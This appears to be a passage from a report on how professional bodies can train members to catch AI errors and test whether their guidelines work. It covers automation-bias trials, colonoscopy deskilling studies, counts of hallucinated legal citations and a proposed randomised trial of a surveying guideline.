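| The test is too small to tell | Keep the existing review and pool results with other firms |

Each entry should lapse when the supplier releases a new model, and the firm should return to its earlier level of review until it has repeated the test. The firm should keep any conversation with the client about values or consent, whatever the test result.

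The guideline should also treat rejecting correct AI output the same way as accepting wrong output. If a disciplinary panel punishes members only for accepting wrong output, they have a reason to overturn anything they doubt. With a 99% accurate AI, this does more harm than good if they overturn more than about one in 200 correct answers. Members who reject AI output on a serious matter should therefore need the same independent evidence as members who change their own answer to match it. They should also find out later whether they or the AI had the right answer.

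## Training requirements and keeping skills

To judge whether AI output is right, professionals need to know how the AI tends to fail and still be able to do enough of the task themselves. Guidelines mostly deal with knowledge of AI, by requiring training. They usually only warn about loss of skill, as the veterinary regulator's advice does.

### What guidelines ask members to know

Pullinger and Rowlands acknowledge that surveyors' knowledge of AI is uneven. Under the RICS standard, members who use AI to deliver surveying services must have at least a basic understanding of:

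- the types of AI system, how they work and how they fail
- the risk of wrong output
- the risk of bias
- how AI systems use data, and the dangers this creates

A firm's AI policy must also set out training, at least once a year, for everyone who buys or uses AI. Staff with access to confidential data need annual training on the risks AI poses to privacy. None of these clauses requires a set number of hours or a test.

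Under the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, lawyers should have a "reasonable understanding" of the particular tool they use, and can draw on someone else's expertise. Knowing the particular tool is probably more useful than knowing about AI in general. A lawyer who knows only that AI makes mistakes would not guess that the Westlaw and Lexis tools described earlier need different checks. But a panel can hardly test whether a lawyer's understanding was reasonable until something has gone wrong, whereas RICS can ask a firm for its training plan at any time.

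UK health regulation favours training throughout a career, which suits a technology that changes every few months.

All three approaches assume that people who understand AI's weaknesses will catch its errors. But Richard Rollo, the Delaware lawyer who had helped lead his firm's AI training, still signed a brief containing fabricated quotations.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Qazi and colleagues tested this assumption in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional resources.

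For half of the doctors, the recommendations were ChatGPT's own, which the researchers treated as free of errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

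Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. Doctors with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those with sound advice. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had good advice. If the planted errors did not affect scores on those three, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

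Wrong advice still misled the doctors in this trial, even though they had taken a substantial course, longer than most firms are likely to provide. The trial cannot show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The training halved the loss if untrained doctors would have lost 28 points overall, but it had no effect if they would have lost 14. Sánchez likewise concludes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective. The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between results with good advice and results with bad advice, as in the mammography experiment.

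In a published reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the doctors' mistakes may have had little to do with automation. The earlier experiment gives this argument some support, because wrong advice credited to a human expert did similar harm. Qazi and colleagues could not separate the effect of automation from the effect of wrong information, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

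The reply is a fair objection to the label "automation bias", but the result is no less worrying. A doctor might ask a colleague about one difficult case a week, whereas a program can advise on every patient and repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals. Doctors also learn over the years which colleagues to trust on which subjects, while a supplier can change a program overnight. If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, though, courses should spend less time on how language models work and more on checking any advice against the facts of the case.

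The same team later tested an addition to the training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 AI-trained doctors worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher, though the range of plausible values was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light gave them new information about each case as well as a reminder to be careful, so the benefit depends on the other models detecting the errors. This trial had no untrained group either.

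### Comparing trained and untrained people

In a 2008 laboratory experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some people to failures of an automated aid while training them to use it. Those people later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others did, but still not completely. The task was running a simulated industrial process, so the result may not carry over to doctors or lawyers.

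A lecture seems to be a weak substitute for that experience. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, followed by a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds but not whether the change was an improvement. Every student attended the lecture, so its effect is unknown.

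A professional body could make the missing comparison cheaply when it introduces a course by randomly assigning members to take it this year or next. After the first group finishes and before the second starts, it could test both groups on the same set of AI outputs, some of them wrong. If the course works, members who have taken it should accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more correct ones.

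### Trainees and qualified professionals

Training in a profession differs from training in AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to decide whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Ten had not yet completed their medical training, and none had formal education in AI. Each clinician read four real case files, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a decision.

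| Correct decisions | Software was right | Software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Completed medical training | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

The trainees seem to have followed the software whether it was right or wrong, while the qualified clinicians were more independent and perhaps too sceptical of good suggestions. The difference was statistically significant, but the right-hand column contains only ten decisions, based on two files. Six of the ten concerned a file in which the researchers had accidentally left a sentence stating that the child had autism. Despite that sentence, both trainees who saw the file with the software's wrong suggestion got it wrong, as did two of the four qualified clinicians.

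Leroy and colleagues recommend AI literacy training before clinics use such software. That may be wise, but their experiment compared people at different stages of their medical careers and did not test a course on AI.

Other studies have also found that trainees are easier to mislead, as Dratsch and colleagues found with radiologists. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the odds of automation bias at the higher level of training were about a tenth of those at the lower level. The researchers want larger studies to confirm this. Knowing the subject probably helps because people can compare the AI's answer with their own idea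 of what the right answer looks like.

### Whether professionals lose skills

If subject knowledge protects people from AI errors, losing it through disuse would make them easier to mislead. The main evidence of such loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

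In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

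A fall of six points in three months is large, and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But Poland also suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

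The results with AI also raise doubts. On days when the tool was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Their skills may have declined so much that even the tool could not make up for it, but a change in the patients would explain the figure just as well. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

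In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The researchers later described their work as hypothesis-generating. They also pointed to aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

A larger follow-up found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

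| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool, but the experienced doctors did not.

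The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the tool, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The trial could also have missed a modest loss. For the experienced group, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 months between the first and last phases, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

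The evidence so far that AI erodes professional skill is suggestive but weak. Almost all of it concerns spotting things on a screen, so it does not show whether a lawyer who stops reading whole judgments becomes worse at interpreting them.

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to something else. They see a danger only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing, faulty or misleading. This test is sensible, but it lets professionals give up fewer skills than it might appear to. A surveyor whose lease-summary program breaks down can usually wait a day, so the ability to read leases quickly may not be worth preserving. But the surveyor still has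 to recognise a missing break clause when the program is working, which takes much of the same knowledge.

### What a training clause could require

Practice on cases where the AI is wrong is the training that most deserves a place in a guideline. The 2008 experiment supports it directly, though only in a laboratory. A paper on sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice but did not test them. Unlike errors planted in live work, these simulations are meant to teach, and participants find out immediately what they missed. This feedback may matter, since people and AI tended to do better together in experiments where participants learned whether their answers were right. The training should also include cases where the AI is right, or members will learn to reject everything.

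Practice without AI is a popular proposal, but less evidence supports it. van de Sande and colleagues want health services to schedule it, and Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, recommend it for trainees. But the Polish doctors still worked without AI in almost half of their examinations after the tool arrived. If their decline was real, regularly working without AI did not prevent it. A clause that requires AI-free days should therefore require somebody to measure the results and tell members how they did.

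The case for limiting trainees' use of AI is mixed, because trainees are easier to mislead but also have the most to gain. The less experienced Norwegian doctors were the only ones who found more polyps with AI, and the medical students with the weakest first answers improved most. Early exposure may also do no lasting harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of doctors trained with AI and doctors trained conventionally, and reported better quality after AI-based training. The study had only six doctors, so it supports allowing trainees to use AI but not requiring it. A more defensible limit than a ban is to make trainees show that they can do a task alone before they rely on AI for it.

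Periodic tests do not preserve skill by themselves, but they are the only item on this list that would reveal a loss. van de Sande and colleagues propose auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators. An individual's routine results are too few for this. A hospital would need about 820 examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the three months before AI. Professional bodies would do better to write test cases with known answers, which every member can attempt and firms can pool.

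A clause that combines these measures might read:

> Before relying on an AI tool for a type of work, a member must complete practice cases in which some of the tool's output is wrong or incomplete, and must learn afterwards which errors they missed and which correct outputs they rejected. A trainee must first show a supervisor that they can do the work without AI. Each year, and after any major change to the tool, the firm must test members on prepared cases, some with AI and some without, and record the two results separately. A member who scores below the agreed level without AI must practise without it, receive feedback, and pass a new test before reviewing AI output alone. The firm must provide working time for practice and tests.

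For surveyors who value shops, the annual test could use ten leases. They would read five without help and five with an AI summary, and write down every term that affects the value. Two of the summaries might omit a break condition or a cap on the service charge. Ten leases are too few to rank individual surveyors reliably, so a firm should confirm a poor result with more cases before restricting anyone's work. But 40 surveyors would produce 200 unaided readings a year, enough to show whether the firm as a whole was getting markedly worse at reading leases.

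## Whether guidelines have reduced over-reliance

No professional body seems to have tested its own guideline the way a firm can test its surveyors each year to see whether they are getting worse at reading leases. The experiments described so far tested procedures, such as answering before seeing the AI's answer. A guideline that requires an effective procedure can still achieve nothing if members don't read it or don't change how they work.

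Legal citations are the best place to look for an effect, because lawyers have had AI guidelines since late 2023 and anyone can check whether a cited case exists.

### The count of invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists court decisions about AI errors in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. A decision normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that someone relied on false AI-generated material, usually an invented case. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases in November 2026. Of these, 462 were from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth so far. Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

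If the decline is real, the error rate has probably fallen faster than the count, because more people now write court documents with AI. MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that 18% of filings showed signs of AI-generated text in 2026, up from 1% three years earlier. AI-assisted documents also tend to cite more law. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined US federal complaints by people without lawyers. Excluding complaints written on standard forms, those flagged as AI-written had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 3.98 in those from before ChatGPT.

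But the decline is partly due to slow recording. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. By late November it had gained 150, at most 117 of them from the fourth quarter, so Charlotin had added at least 33 older decisions late. An earlier snapshot suggests a longer delay. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May, but the November figures imply that courts had by then issued about 1,630 of the decisions it now lists, if second-quarter decisions came at an even pace. About one in nine of those was therefore missing in May. The third-quarter figure may rise enough to remove much of the decline, and the fourth-quarter figure is too incomplete to use.

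A tracker can also miss cases when a legal publisher changes its wording. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a search alert for decisions about invented citations that stopped working shortly before the third quarter, around when the database changed its warning notice. Charlotin also relies on referrals and automated searches, so the change may have had little effect on the count.

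Other trackers don't yet have the later data needed to confirm the decline. Macintosh Zheng (2026) found 211 nonexistent cases in 111 Canadian decisions, but stopped counting on 10 March 2026. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 220 US federal cases in the first quarter of 2026, with no later figure for comparison.

### Rival explanations

Six explanations could account for a falling count, and each predicts something different:

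| Explanation | What else should happen | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Unedited AI drafts contain fewer invented cases | The same prompts, repeated on every new model |
| Better checking tools | Invented cases become rarer, but misuse of real cases does not | Error rates of similar lawyers with and without the tools |
| Guidelines | Lawyers improve more than people without lawyers, and sooner where guidance came sooner | Quarterly counts by state and type of filer |
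| Sanctions | Errors fall in a court after it publishes a penalty | Filings in that court and similar courts, before and after |
| Slow recording | Counts for past quarters keep rising | Copies of the database from fixed dates |
| Less reporting | A random sample of filings contains as many errors as before | Regular audits of such a sample |

Newer models do not always make fewer citation errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from early models were invented or had the wrong case name. The share fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also wrote more citations per document and chose less famous cases, which take longer to check. The tests did not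 include models released in 2026, so they do not refute Charlotin's explanation for that year.

Checking tools have probably helped with invented cases in particular. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project that match citations against a collection of more than 18 million and let AI assistants look up real cases. Automated checking of everything else is less reliable. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find errors they had planted in legal briefs, it found 84.4% of them, but judging from its overall score, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

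By Vaquill's count, American lawyers appeared in 14 of the database's entries from 2024, the year the American Bar Association issued Opinion 512. That number rose to 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. The guidance clearly did not stop the increase, though the increase might have been even larger without it, since AI use was growing quickly. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, also observes that the problem persists despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

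People who represent themselves offer a useful comparison because lawyers' guidelines do not apply to them. They account for 885 of the American entries, and lawyers for 587. A bar association could plot each group's entries by quarter. If only lawyers improved, guidelines or professional discipline would be a likely cause, whereas equal improvement in both groups would suggest better technology. The comparison is imperfect because lawyers can afford better tools.

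Separating the effect of guidelines from that of sanctions is harder, because both apply to lawyers and both became more common over the same period. States issued their guidance at different times, so researchers could compare states that had guidance but few publicised penalties with states that had many publicised penalties but no guidance. They would have to date each error by when the lawyer filed the document. The Delaware court, for example, fined Richard Rollo in November for a brief he had signed in January. With delays like this, a count by decision date could show errors falling after a new guideline when they had started falling before it.

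Less reporting would also reduce the count. A judge who has seen a dozen invented cases may not write about the next one. Opposing lawyers do have a reason to tell the court about fabricated citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a California appeal in which the court refused to make the offending side pay sanctions to its opponents, partly because they had not done so. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) notes a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make US courts report all AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would make lists of sanctions more complete but would still miss errors that nobody noticed.

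An audit avoids that problem because auditors check documents whether or not anyone has complained. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of the errors. Courts could audit a random sample of filings from each period they want to compare. If 2% of filings in the first period contained an invented case, auditors would need about 2,300 filings per period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%.

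### Whether subtler errors are replacing invented cases

Fewer invented cases would be less reassuring if lawyers were making other errors instead. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote in February that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases". Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of polished filings that have real citations but that no lawyer seems to have thought about. Hicks reports that when Harvey, a legal AI company, tested AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

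These accounts show that subtle errors occur, but not that they are becoming more common. If the number of invented cases halves and the number of false quotations stays the same, false quotations will make up a larger share of the errors judges see. Judges may also find more false quotations because they now read citations more suspiciously. Charlotin's database classifies each error, so researchers could count false quotations and misdescribed cases separately by quarter, but the counts would omit misdescriptions that nobody had checked against the original case.

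A guideline that tells lawyers to confirm that every case exists could appear to succeed while clients still receive bad arguments. *Is this Citation on Point?* asks whether AI-assisted checks are an adequate safeguard if they do not test whether a cited case supports the lawyer's statement.

### Counts in the UK

Matthew Lee, a barrister, knew of two or three British cases involving AI hallucinations or fake citations in February 2025. By October 2026 his collection had 100 entries, which he analyses in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). People without lawyers account for 64 of them, lawyers or their teams for 18, and mixed or unclear cases for the other 18. The collection includes suspected and disputed errors, and some entries may concern the same judgment.

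The Employment Tribunal has 24 entries and the County Court has only five, though the County Court hears most civil claims in England and Wales. The County Court publishes few of its judgments, which probably explains the difference better than how people use AI. The 18 entries involving lawyers are too few to show a trend, since the number could halve from one year to the next by chance.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases of undisclosed AI use or other AI problems in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The Bureau searched only published judgments. Its total cannot be compared with Lee's, which covers a longer period and the whole of the UK. In one of the Bureau's cases, a police officer had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a mother's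 interviews into the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible. The officer over-relied on AI by giving it a task it should not have had, but a count of fake citations would miss this because the case involved none.

### Whether codes and policies change conduct

Researchers have tested professional codes more directly in other fields. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short ethical dilemmas. Telling participants to consider the code had no observable effect on their decisions.

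This should concern any body whose guideline mainly restates principles, although the dilemmas were hypothetical and nobody was going to enforce the code. A 2010 review of earlier research by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño found that enforcing a code was linked to fewer unethical choices, while merely having one made no detectable difference. Both findings concern people who know they face an ethical choice, unlike a lawyer who believes an invented case is real.

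The largest study of AI policies, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), examined 5,114 scientific journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and nearly all of those allowed authors to use AI if they disclosed it. AI-generated text increased at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. The researchers also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI for writing.

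The title is harsher than the evidence warrants. Authors' use of AI does not show that a policy permitting it has failed, and the researchers did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to affect the papers. The low disclosure rate is stronger evidence against the policies, because most of them require disclosure. He and Bu estimate that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. However, they looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements, and some journals ask authors to disclose AI use in a cover letter. Disclosure rose from 0.01% of papers in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. But two-thirds of the disclosing papers were in journals with policies, about the same as those journals' share of all papers, so the policies may not have caused the increase.

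The journals also did not measure whether authors accept AI errors, which matters most for judging over-reliance. An author can disclose AI use and still include a false reference, or check every line and still hide that they used AI.

### What surveys can establish

Guidelines cannot change the conduct of members who don't know about them, and only about a fifth of the vets in the BVA survey described earlier knew of an AI policy at their workplace. Meanwhile, AI use has become normal even among summer associates, who are law students working temporarily at firms. Hicks cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of them used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

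A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries. More than half of the employees who used AI admitted to hiding it or presenting its work as their own, and about two-thirds had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. The survey covered employees in general. Professionals who risk their licence may do these things less often, or may just be less willing to admit them.

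A professional body that asks members "Do you follow our guidance?" will mostly hear what they think they should say. It can get better answers by asking factual questions about the guideline, such as whether it allows client data in a public chatbot, and by asking what members did on their last piece of AI-assisted work.

A professional body that surveys its members about undisclosed AI use can protect them with a coin toss. Each member tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell from a "yes" whether that member has used AI without disclosing it, but the body can still estimate the overall rate. If 70% of members say yes, about 50 percentage points come from members who tossed heads. The other 20 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of members have used AI without telling anyone. The method needs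 a larger sample than a direct question, and some members will ignore the result of the toss.

### A trial of the guideline itself

A randomised trial could test whether a guideline reduces over-reliance, a question that counts and surveys leave open. For example, a body of surveyors that has drafted a guideline on AI lease summaries could recruit firms and randomly assign half to adopt it in January and the rest to keep their existing rules until July. In June, it would give both groups the same leases and AI summaries, some with planted errors, and compare the share of those errors that reviewers accept. Firms would have less reason to refuse to take part because all of them would eventually adopt the guideline.

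The trial should take place before the body publishes the guideline. Otherwise, firms due to receive it later may start following it early. Researchers should compare the groups as originally assigned, even if some firms in the first group ignore the guideline, because that is a failure the trial is meant to detect.

To work out how many planted errors it needs, the body must decide what improvement would be worth having. Suppose reviewers now accept 40% of errors and the body hopes to reduce this to 25%. The standard formula for each group is:

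*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.40 and *p*₂ is 0.25. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The term in square brackets, 0.4275, measures chance variation in the two groups, and the divisor is the square of the hoped-for fall of 0.15. The result is about 149 planted errors per group.

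That would be enough if every error were an independent test, but reviewers at one firm share training, deadlines and a manager. If one accepts an error, the others are more likely to accept errors too. Researchers measure this similarity with a correlation, where 0 means colleagues are no more alike than strangers and 1 means they always do the same. With ten planted errors per firm and a correlation of 0.1, the body must multiply its sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. It then needs about 283 errors per group, which requires 29 firms in each group and 58 in total.

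Planting more errors in each firm helps less than recruiting more firms. With 30 errors per firm, the trial would still need 20 firms in each group. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a fall from 40% to 35%, would require about 280 firms per group at ten errors each, so the body would have to work with other professional bodies or accept that it cannot measure so small an effect. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that a pilot study should check.

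Most of the summaries should be correct, so that the trial can also measure how often reviewers reject good output. For example, ten reviewers at each firm could read ten summaries each, with ten errors planted unpredictably among the 100. Some errors should be omissions, as in a firm's own tests. People who do not know which group a firm belongs to should score the answers.

Adding a third group of firms could separate the effect of the guideline from that of its procedures. These firms would get no guideline, only software that hides the AI's summary until the reviewer has listed the important clauses. If they improved as much as the guideline group, the body would do better to promote the software than to add to the guideline. The third group would bring the total to 87 firms, and the body would need more to detect a small difference between the software and the guideline.

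Several safeguards would make the trial ethical:

- The test uses invented or closed files, with no confidential information, and nobody can send the results to a client.
- An independent ethics committee approves the plan, and staff know that some AI output will contain deliberate errors.
- Reviewers can refuse to let researchers use their results. Employers and disciplinary panels never see individual scores.
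- Firms in the later group keep all their existing checks, and the body tells every firm immediately if a test reveals a danger to clients.
- Afterwards, reviewers learn which errors they missed and which correct summaries they rejected.

The main weakness is that people who know about a test may read more carefully than usual. Mixing the test files into ordinary work would reduce this, provided the software stops the test files from leaving the firm. Extra care would probably affect both groups, so the difference between them should be more reliable than either group's error rate. The body should also repeat the test a year later, because members may follow a new guideline closely for a few months and then forget it.

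### Indicators to publish every year

A professional body that cannot run a trial can publish figures that are easier to collect, but each can improve while over-reliance stays the same. A poorly chosen denominator can also make the problem look almost nonexistent. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from a company that sells legal software, compares about 955 American cases in Charlotin's database with 40 million cases filed since January 2023, and reports one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. This rate understates the problem because the 40 million cases include those in which nobody used AI, and the database contains only errors that someone caught.

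| Indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Published decisions about AI errors | They fall when judges stop writing about errors, and rise when opponents look harder |
| Errors that firms report themselves | A rise may mean more honesty, and punishing firms that report will produce a fall |
| Firms with an AI policy and trained staff | Rollo's firm had a policy and more than 200 trained employees |
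| Members who can answer questions about the guideline | Members may know a rule and ignore it |
| Clients told about AI use | More notices may only reflect more AI use |
| Invented sources in a random sample of work | The audit misses false descriptions of real sources |
| Planted errors that reviewers accept | Firms can plant easy errors, and reviewers can reject everything |
| Correct AI output that reviewers reject | Reviewers can lower the figure by accepting everything |

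The professional body should publish the last two figures together. It should write the test files itself, keep some of them secret and reuse a few each year, so that a change in the results does not just reflect an easier test. It should also record which AI tool each firm used. If acceptance of planted errors stays at 40% while a better model halves the number of errors in everyday work, clients will be safer, but not because of the guideline.
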